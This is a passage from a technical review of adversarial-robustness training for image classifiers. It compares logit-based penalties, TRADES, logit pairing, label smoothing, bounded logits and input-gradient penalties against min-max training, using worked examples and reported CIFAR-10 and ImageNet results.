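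### What a small logit movement guarantees

Write z for the logits at the original input, z′ for the logits at the changed input, and Δ = z′ − z for the movement. To change a correct prediction, an attacker has to bring some wrong class j level with the correct class y. The gap between their logits changes by Δ_y − Δ_j, which can't exceed √2 times the Euclidean length of Δ. A correct prediction therefore survives whenever

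‖Δ‖₂ < margin / √2

A limit on how far the logits can move guarantees little by itself, because the movement has to be small relative to the margin. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the margin is 2, so any movement of the logits shorter than 1.41 leaves the prediction unchanged. If the logits were 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the margin would be 0.02, and a movement of 0.015 could be enough to change the prediction.

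A classifier is guaranteed to be robust only if its prediction stays the same for every input change within the perturbation budget. Limits on the Lipschitz constant can prove this, but penalties on the output layer can't, because they measure how far the outputs move for only one change at a time or don't measure it at all.

### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the logit movement to limit the cross-entropy L at the changed input:

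L(z′) ≤ L(z) + Δ·∇L(z) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

The first term is the loss at the original input. The second is the sum of each logit's movement times the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. This derivative is the probability of the class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one, so computing it takes no extra backward pass. The third term is a quarter of the squared length of the movement.

The factor of ¼ comes from the curvature of cross-entropy. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at z′ equals the first two terms plus ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between z and z′. Its diagonal entries are p_i(1 − p_i) and its off-diagonal entries are −p_i p_j, where p_i is the probability of class i. The absolute values in row i add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most ½. The largest such row sum of a symmetric matrix limits how much it can stretch any vector, so ΔᵀHΔ is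 at most ½‖Δ‖₂², and half of that is ¼‖Δ‖₂². No smaller constant would always work, because the curvature is exactly ½ when two classes have probability ½ each and their logits start to move apart at equal speed.

In the same example, the attack moved the logits to 2, 2.5 and 0 and raised the loss from 0.170 to 1.024. The original class probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the derivatives are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. The logits move by −1, 1.5 and 0, so the second term is 0.156 + 0.171 = 0.327. The squared length of this movement is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and a quarter of that is 0.813. The bound is 0.170 + 0.327 + 0.813 = 1.310, somewhat above the true loss of 1.024.

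The bound is loose because it grows even when changes to the logits don't increase the loss. Adding 2 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged but adds ¼ × 12 = 3 to the bound. The gap also widens as the logits move further, since cross-entropy eventually rises in proportion to the distance moved while the bound rises with its square.

### TRADES and the divergence between outputs

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had already proposed an objective based on how much the outputs move. They split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right, but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change causes an error. Their method, TRADES, minimises a smooth upper bound on each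 part. TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

The first part of the TRADES objective is the loss on the original image. The second compares the class probabilities p at the original input with the probabilities p′ at a changed input, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the divergence, the objective is

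L(z) + β · max KL(p′ ‖ p), where KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_i p′_i log(p′_i / p_i)

and β sets the weight of the second part. A few PGD steps search for the changed input with the largest divergence. The correct label appears only in the first part, so the second part rewards consistency whether or not the prediction is right.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the three-class example it is 0.675 in the order above and 0.527 in the other order. The second figure is exactly what the first two terms of the quadratic bound leave out:

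L(z′) = L(z) + Δ·∇L(z) + KL(p ‖ p′)

Here the three terms sum to the true loss, 0.170 + 0.327 + 0.527 = 1.024. This identity follows from the definition of cross-entropy and holds for any movement. The quadratic bound therefore replaces a KL divergence with ¼‖Δ‖₂². TRADES keeps a divergence but drops the middle term, which can be negative when a change helps the classifier.

Both methods need a changed input at every training step, and You and Lee's inequality holds only for the change that produced z′. Suppose a single-step search finds a change with a loss of 0.5 and a bound of 0.7, but another allowed change raises the loss to 1.2. The training objective is then 0.7, well below the worst-case loss. If the search found the worst change, the bound there would cap the loss for every allowed change, but PGD can miss that change.

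### Gains over single-step training

You and Lee designed their quadratic bound for fast adversarial training, which searches with a single gradient step. They kept the search from each of nine existing training methods but replaced the loss at the changed input with the bound. The table gives their results, in percent, for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Most of the methods listed are variants of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that choose the starting point or the step size differently.

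| Search method | Robust accuracy: usual loss | Robust accuracy: bound | Clean accuracy: usual loss | Clean accuracy: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT | 37.22 | 41.53 | 90.02 | 87.63 |
| Free-AT | 41.38 | 42.82 | 75.99 | 72.98 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.34 | 38.48 | 84.32 | 71.13 |
| ELLE-A | 43.52 | 45.51 | 82.14 | 77.60 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17 | 47.00 | 81.21 | 80.76 |
| FGSM-GA | 45.75 | 47.33 | 82.93 | 79.75 |
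| FGSM-UAP | 47.75 | 47.76 | 81.62 | 79.70 |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41 | 48.35 | 81.48 | 80.45 |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33 | 49.91 | 81.53 | 80.24 |

Six of the nine methods gained between 1.4 and 4.3 points of robust accuracy, two hardly changed, and FGSM-RS lost almost five. Clean accuracy fell in every case. N-FGSM with the bound came within 1.4 points of ordinary ten-step training and took 0.70 hours instead of 2.34. TRADES, also with ten steps, reached 50.16% robust accuracy and 82.11% clean accuracy in 3.50 hours. Its natural error was therefore 17.89%, and its boundary error, measured with AutoAttack, was at least 31.95%.

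FGSM-RS takes one step from a random starting point and is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the single-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. You and Lee suggest that the bound then smooths the loss around uninformative changes. But the effect varies with the network, and on a wider one the bound raised FGSM-RS's robust accuracy from 45.18% to 46.65%.

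To preserve clean accuracy, You and Lee also tried starting with the bound and gradually returning to the usual loss. With ten-step PGD, this version improved clean accuracy to 82.78% and robust accuracy to 49.02%. It also raised FGSM-CKPT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 5.71%, an almost complete failure, to 21.54%.

The smaller gains are less certain. In a separate experiment at the same budget, You and Lee report 48.98% for N-FGSM with the usual loss. That is 3.8 points above the figure in the table, a larger difference than the gain of about two points from the bound in either experiment. The separate experiment also varied the budget, and the bound's advantage with ten-step PGD shrank from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255, as expected for a bound that gets looser with distance.

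### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had earlier penalised the squared distance between the logits directly:

training loss + λ‖z′ − z‖₂²

This is the last term of the quadratic bound, multiplied by an adjustable weight. In min-max training, the network learns to classify a changed picture of a cat as a cat, but nothing in the loss links that picture to its original. Kannan and colleagues hoped that pairing the two would make the network rely on meaningful features.

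The most striking result for logit pairing was on ImageNet, against attacks of up to ten steps at a budget of 16/255. Each attack was targeted, meaning it aimed for one chosen wrong class. Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images gave 3.9% robust accuracy, and adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code significantly reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their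 published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

Engstrom and colleagues also note that the method departs from the min-max objective in two ways. It keeps a loss term on unaltered images, whereas min-max training uses only the altered image with the highest loss. It also trains on targeted examples, so the inner search lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. A network that resists attacks aimed at one random class may still fail when the attacker can choose the easiest class.

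On smaller images, some benefit remained. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) reports that logit pairing on CIFAR-10 reached 48.3% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack, compared with 45.2% for min-max training. Under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, the lead shrank to 46.1% against 45.4%, a difference of seven images out of the 1,000 tested.

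Summers and Dinneen trace much of the gain from pairing to the size of the logits. Multiplying the logits by a factor c multiplies the pairing penalty by c², so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits, without changing any predictions. In their experiment, pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits, from 8.31 to 4.02. Penalising large logits in ordinary min-max training, without pairing, recovered slightly more than half of the improvement under a ten-step attack.

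### Shrinking the logits without a search

If smaller logits help, a network might learn them from ordinary images, with no search for harmful changes. Kannan and colleagues came across this possibility in a control experiment. Clean logit pairing applies the pairing penalty to two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. It contains no information about small changes to an image, but it seemed to make networks robust. They suspected that it worked by shrinking the logits, and tested a direct penalty on their size, which they named logit squeezing:

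L(z) + (λ/2)‖z‖₂²

Squeezing with Gaussian noise added to the training images reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Clean logit pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

Label smoothing is an older technique with a similar effect. It takes a share α of the correct class's target probability, which is normally 1, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the correct logit and each of the others is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. At α = 0.95 the best gap is only 0.42. Without smoothing, cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial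 Robustness*, prove that minimizing cross-entropy requires infinite logits, while both smoothing and squeezing make the best logits finite.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, asked whether these methods could replace adversarial training altogether. They began with an estimate of the smallest harmful change. If the network is roughly linear near an image, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can reduce the gap between the correct logit z_y and another logit z_j by at most ε‖∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_j‖₁. The prediction changes when this equals the gap, at

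ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_j‖₁

The estimate is the logit gap divided by the size of the gradient gap. With a logit gap of 2 and a gradient gap of size 40, it is 0.05, or about 13/255. The smallest of these ratios over all wrong classes is exactly the certified radius for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is only an approximation and guarantees no robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate by using it to predict how many images a model would still classify correctly under attack. For a min-max model on CIFAR-10, they predicted 55.0%, and the model's accuracy under a single-step attack was 56.2%. But a single-step attack relies on the same linear approximation as the estimate, and 20 steps of PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 45.8%. On MNIST, where the budget is much larger, the predicted accuracy was 56.7% and the measured accuracy was 95.3%.

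Shafahi and colleagues found that min-max training shrinks both the logit gap and the gradient gap, and that robustness improves because the gradient gap shrinks more. They hoped to imitate min-max training by forcing the logits down, which they hoped would also shrink the gradients.

### The role of Gaussian noise

Shrinking the logits did not work on its own. An MNIST network trained with label smoothing alone classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly but none under a 40-step attack. Smoothing shrank the gradient gap, but it also shrank the logit gap, and the ratio became slightly worse. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1 gave about 12% robust accuracy by itself and 77% with smoothing. Squeezing with the same noise reached 79%.

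Shafahi and colleagues explain that without noise the penalty acts only on the training images, so the network's output can still change sharply between them. Adding noise extends the penalty to the region around each image. The network then has to produce small, consistent logits for many noisy copies of an image, which favours smaller gradients.

Noise still tests a typical change, not the worst one. If a linear score's gradient has the same size g at each of MNIST's 784 pixels, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically moves the score by 0.5 × √784 × g = 14g. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can push them all in the harmful direction and move the score by 0.3 × 784 × g, or about 235g, which is about 17 times as far as the noise moves it.

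On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues combined heavy squeezing with noise and reported about 50% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with about 47% for the published min-max model of Mądry and colleagues. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 90.5% against 87.3%, and training took about a quarter as much computation. When they attacked the squeezed model harder, nine random restarts made little difference, but 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy from 49.7% to 40.9%. They acknowledge that it is less robust than the min-max model against such attacks.

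Another of their results looks like gradient masking. One CIFAR-10 network trained with heavy label smoothing and noise had 33.9% accuracy under a 20-step attack but only 2.0% under a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when the weaker attack reduces accuracy more. The run may have gone wrong, since most of the other smoothed networks did not show this pattern.

### Stronger attacks

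In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with clean logit pairing and squeezing, because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. They searched for the most effective step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images under a standard PGD attack and under the strongest attack. The perturbation limits are 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is twice the usual one, which is why even min-max training scores poorly on that dataset.

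| Training | MNIST: standard | MNIST: strongest | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Min-max training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

The two methods trained without adversarial examples lost almost all their robustness. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that these methods can create many separate peaks, where PGD gets stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a harmful change.

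Adversarial logit pairing still had a small advantage under the strongest attack, but this depended on the training method it was added to. It raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 when added to training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images. It lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST and from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 when added to min-max training.

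Label smoothing fared no better than squeezing. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing and no adversarial examples, and measured 41.7% accuracy after ten PGD steps, 34.4% after 20 and 7.2% after 1,000. Over the same range, accuracy with min-max training fell only from 46.1% to 45.2%. On CIFAR-100, ten steps reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.9%. Kannan and colleagues had measured only 1.6% accuracy for label smoothing on ImageNet.

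Targeted attacks can also break these networks. Kanai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with squeezing or smoothing, again without adversarial examples, and attacked them at 8/255. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left an 18-layer network with 20.1% accuracy after squeezing and 27.6% after smoothing. They took this as evidence that the methods do more than mask gradients. However, a targeted version of PGD with five restarts reduced both networks to 0.0%. On MNIST at half the usual budget, accuracy under the same targeted attack was 39.8% with squeezing, 37.9% with smoothing and 27.7% with neither, so the methods may provide some protection on easy images against small changes.

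Kanai and colleagues conclude that logit penalties are too weak against strong attacks but still useful against practical ones, such as untargeted attacks. The second claim doesn't hold against an attacker who knows the model. An input that fools the classifier into choosing a specific wrong class is also a successful untargeted attack, so a network with 0.0% accuracy under a targeted attack has no untargeted robustness at the same perturbation budget.

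The heavily squeezed model of Shafahi and colleagues was wider than the networks in these tests and used a much larger penalty and more noise. Its 40.9% accuracy under 1,000 attack steps is far better than 1.7%. But they increased the steps and restarts only in separate tests and did not report a targeted attack, so the model's true robust accuracy could be much lower.

### Why small logits are not enough

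Limiting the size of the logits does not protect a prediction, because however small the limit is, the logits can still move enough within it to change the prediction. If every logit lies between −B and B, the margin is at most 2B, but the gap between two logits can change by as much as 4B, from 2B to −2B.

If the logits in the earlier example are divided by 100, they move from 0.03, 0.01 and 0 to 0.02, 0.025 and 0. The squared movement is 10,000 times smaller and the loss rises by only about 0.01, but the same change to the input still makes the prediction wrong. The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap is unchanged because both shrink by a factor of 100. Cross-entropy on the original image discourages this shrinking because it rises from 0.17 to 1.08. TRADES and the quadratic bound keep this loss at full weight. Squeezing counteracts its effect, and heavy label smoothing removes most of the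 incentive for a large margin.

Small logits can also misdirect an attack. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

∇_x L = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇_x z_j − ∇_x z_y)

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the second class has 2.7 times the weight of the third, so the attack pushes mainly towards the second. Dividing the logits by 100 makes the two weights almost equal. With ten classes and small logits, an untargeted attack pushes towards nine classes at once, and these pushes can partly cancel. A targeted attack avoids this by pushing towards only one class, which probably helps to explain why it succeeded completely where other attacks had left some accuracy. Gradient masking can therefore result from logits that are too small as well as too large.

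### Bounded logits

A network's architecture can also limit its logits, without a penalty in the loss. The obvious way is to pass each logit through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by a constant. Kanai and colleagues prove that training then pushes the function's input towards infinity, because the hyperbolic tangent approaches 1 but never reaches it. In their experiments, networks with small final logits were still vulnerable if the values before the function were large.

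They replaced the tangent with a similar curve that has a highest and a lowest point:

g(z) = 2(zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²) − 1, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z})

The function g peaks at about 1.2 when z is about 2.4, then falls slowly towards 1. Increasing z past the peak doesn't raise the output, so the function's input and output both stay finite. The constant that multiplies g has to stay fixed, because a network that can adjust it will increase it and undo the limit. Without adversarial examples in training, accuracy under the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.0%, the same as with squeezing or smoothing.

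Kanai and colleagues recommend combining the bounded function with min-max training. Against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, adding the function raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.5% on an 18-layer network and from 53.1% to 55.9% on a wider one. The gains disappeared under the targeted attack, where accuracy went from 46.1% to 46.2% on the 18-layer network and from 51.6% to 51.0% on the wider one. TRADES reached 49.9% and 53.8% under the same attack. The function reduced the average factor by which the 18-layer network's convolutional layers can stretch a change in their input, from 17.1 to 4.4. Since targeted robustness hardly improved, the margins between logits probably shrank along with the logits' movement.

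## When does penalising the input gradient match min-max training?

A network with limited logits can still react sharply to small changes in its input. An input-gradient penalty targets that sensitivity directly by adding the steepness of the loss around each training image to the training loss. For years researchers considered it much weaker than min-max training. On ImageNet it has since come within five percentage points of min-max training's robust accuracy, while taking about 63% of the time per batch. However, the gap is small only when the allowed perturbations are small, and the network needs smooth activation functions.

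### Deriving the penalty

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x and g for the input gradient there. A small change δ gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g

and an attacker wants δ·g to be as large as the budget allows. Suppose the gradient has two entries, 3 and −4, and ε is 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves the first pixel up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.1. The loss rises by about 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is ε times the 1-norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the two pixels share a total length of 0.1, and the best move is along the gradient itself. The loss then rises by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is ε times the 2-norm.

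Every norm on the input change pairs in this way with a norm on the gradient, its dual norm ‖g‖_*. The first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is

max_δ ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_*

and minimising the right-hand side requires no search. The attribution objective of Chen and colleagues includes a penalty of this kind as a special case.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) used the estimate to connect the penalty with adversarial training. If training averages the loss on an image and the loss on a copy altered by one gradient step of size ε, the average is, to first order, ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*, so this training is itself a gradient penalty when ε is small. The paper also proved that, in a typical ReLU network before training, the estimated rise in loss for a fixed change per pixel grows with the square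 root of the number of input values. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the network should start out about seven times as vulnerable.

Many versions of the penalty square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the square from an attacker who can make a change δ of any length but has ‖δ‖²/(2c) subtracted from the gain. The best such attack has length c‖g‖_* and a net gain of (c/2)‖g‖_*². Squaring concentrates the penalty on the images with the largest gradients.

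### Where the estimate falls short

The estimate is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the one-layer model used earlier, the correct class has a score of 1.5, ‖w‖₁ is 3 and the logistic loss is 0.201. At that score, the loss falls by 0.182 per unit increase in score, so the 1-norm of the input gradient is 0.182 × 3 = 0.547. The estimate is therefore 0.201 + 0.547ε, while the true worst-case loss is the logistic loss at a score of 1.5 − 3ε.

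| Budget ε | First-order estimate | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.749 | 1.701 |

For a one-layer model, the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is always too low, because the logistic loss is convex and so lies above its tangent. In a deep network, the loss can curve either way, so the estimate can be too low or too high.

The penalty can be close to zero even when the attack succeeds. At ε = 0.6, the attacker lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.3, which makes the prediction wrong. With all the weights ten times as large, the attacker lowers the score from 15 to −3, and the prediction is still wrong. But the loss is almost flat at a score of 15, so the estimate drops from 0.530 to about 0.000006, while the true worst-case loss rises from 0.854 to 3.049. A network that already classifies its training images correctly could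 therefore lower this objective by scaling up its logits.

The same effect occurs on real images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the input gradients of an undefended ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradients' 1-norm averaged 3,013 overall, but only 0.03 on the 0.25% of images where a ten-step PGD attack failed. AutoAttack reduced the network's robust accuracy to zero, so harmful changes existed for those images too, and the tiny gradients had kept PGD from finding them.

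Finlay and Oberman work out what else a guarantee would require. They use a loss equal to the largest wrong output minus the correct one, which is negative when the prediction is right. No change within the budget can alter the prediction if

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε) < 0

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate. Ordinary training lowers the first term and the gradient penalty lowers the second, but an exact gradient penalty doesn't limit the third. For a deep network, Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω from samples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their estimate implied an error of at most 55.30% for one penalised network, but their attacks produced an error of 58.69%. They accordingly call the result a heuristic measure of robustness.

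### Double backpropagation

To reduce the penalty, training differentiates it with respect to the weights, but the penalty already contains a derivative. Double backpropagation therefore differentiates twice. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The software records both passes, adds the norm of the gradient to the loss, and differentiates the total with respect to the weights by going back through both passes.

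The first round takes two of the method's five passes per batch, and the second takes the equivalent of three. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, a batch took 1.848 seconds, about 2.5 times as long as in ordinary training but 63% as long as in PGD-3 training.

Finlay and Oberman found a way around the second derivative. They compute the direction d of the gradient, treat it as fixed, and measure how much the loss changes over a short step h:

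‖g‖₂² ≈ ( (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h )²

Differentiating this expression takes only ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. On ImageNet, training took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an undefended network. The step also captures some of the curvature between x and x + hd, which an exact gradient misses. However, the network is trained on slightly altered images, so the method resembles single-step adversarial training with a very small step.

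### Why researchers distrusted the penalty

In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted to improve accuracy on new data rather than protect against attacks. They reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output, and added a training penalty to enforce this.

Others later turned the idea into a defence. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) recounts that Ororbia and colleagues rediscovered the formula under the name DataGrad, but approximated it by searching for adversarial examples and penalising the change in loss. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reports that the paper introducing defensive distillation, another defence, also mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence, though nobody had yet analysed how well it worked.

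Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran such tests on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of small pictures of letters. Their penalised networks were good at resisting adversarial examples made for other networks. At large budgets, the penalised networks generally did better than networks trained on single-step examples. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks on their own gradients, and the paper's accuracy tests relied on single-step attacks.

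Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at MNIST digits altered by attacks. Participants judged that 16.4% of the digits altered to fool penalised networks looked most like the attacker's target class, compared with 2.0% for an undefended network. An attack that turns a 0 into something people read as a 6 hasn't really fooled the classifier, so accuracy figures for such attacks understate how well the penalty works.

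The main theoretical objection to penalising the input gradient was that the gradient describes the loss only very close to a training image. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats this objection and calls double backpropagation insufficient as a defence, though it reports evidence that a gradient penalty helps when combined with adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman add that researchers were suspicious of any new defence based on small gradients because several earlier ones had turned out to mask gradients.

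Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggested that the penalty works at small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with six convolutional layers and attacked them at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Gradient penalties and seven-step PGD training gave nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The choice between the 1-norm and the 2-norm for the penalty made little difference at this budget. One concern was that, as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images.

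Finlay and Oberman also tested larger budgets. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods and counted the most successful attack on each image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
| Min-max, trained at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| Min-max, trained at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |

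They describe min-max training as about five points more robust than penalising the input gradient at both budgets. At 8/255, that gap holds only for the min-max network trained at the smaller budget. The min-max network trained at 8/255 was almost 13 points more robust than the penalised one, although its clean accuracy was lower.

### The ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain 1-norm penalty, with exact double backpropagation and only unaltered training images. They minimised

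0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Relative to the loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the derivation gives, so it corresponds to a linearised attack at 6/255. The network was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which they trained for 100 passes through ImageNet from an already trained starting point. For comparison they trained the same network with PGD-3 at 4/255, following the strongest published recipe. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

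| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Min-max (PGD-3) | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the min-max network's robust accuracy at 4/255. The gap grew with the budget, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, as expected from a first-order estimate. The comparison favours the penalty at the two smaller budgets, because min-max training aimed at those budgets might have done better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a 100-step PGD attack to test budgets up to 32/255, and found that the gap widened further but stayed below ten points.

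A heavier penalty narrows the gap but lowers clean accuracy. Changing the weights from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment is less convincing. At a perturbation size of 8/255, an 18-layer network reached 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with min-max training, and the penalised network had much higher clean accuracy (77.74% against 69.81%). But this min-max baseline is weak, and its label suggests it was trained at 4/255, half the perturbation size used in the test. An 18-layer network that You and Lee trained with ten-step PGD had almost nine points higher robust accuracy than the penalised network, and higher clean accuracy too.

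Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues presented their work at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024. No other group appears to have published a replication or refutation of the ImageNet result.

### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier studies had used almost the same penalty with much worse results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the activation function. The usual ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. SiLU maps an input u to u/(1 + e^{−u}).

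A single unit shows why ReLU's kink causes trouble. Suppose a unit receives u = 100x − 1 and its output adds directly to the loss. With ReLU, the output and its derivative are both zero at x = 0, so the penalty is zero, even though raising x by 0.03 raises u to 2 and the loss by 2. The derivative also stays zero when the weights change slightly, so the penalty gives training no signal to correct this. With SiLU, the slope at u = −1 is 0.072, and the estimated rise in the loss is 0.03 × 100 × 0.072, or about 0.22. That is still far below the true rise of about 2, but it changes smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce it.

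To measure the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GELUs or SiLUs. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each version, including the ReLU one, before applying each robust training method for 50 passes through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Min-max: clean | Min-max: robust |
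|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty and one point under min-max training. With either smooth activation, the penalised network was within three points of the min-max network in robust accuracy and slightly more accurate on clean images.

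The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% means that its training broke down, so the table doesn't show how robust a penalised ReLU network can become. Finlay and Oberman had trained a ReLU network on ImageNet without such a collapse, using a squared 2-norm penalty and finite differences. Their heavier penalty raised top-5 accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. Their training may have avoided collapse partly because a short finite-difference step can cross a kink that an exact gradient cannot capture.

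Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that even smooth networks collapsed when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, so a fixed step size works poorly. Earlier attempts may have failed partly for this reason.

### Testing for gradient masking

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for gradient masking by strengthening the standard AutoAttack. Doubling the steps in its gradient-based attacks from 100 to 200 raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08 points.

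They also tested the penalised network on adversarial examples made against the min-max network. Its accuracy was 63.59% on these examples and 54% under a 100-step PGD attack using its own gradients. If those gradients were misleading, one would expect the examples from the min-max network to lower accuracy more than the PGD attack did. Robust accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew, as it should when an attack works properly.

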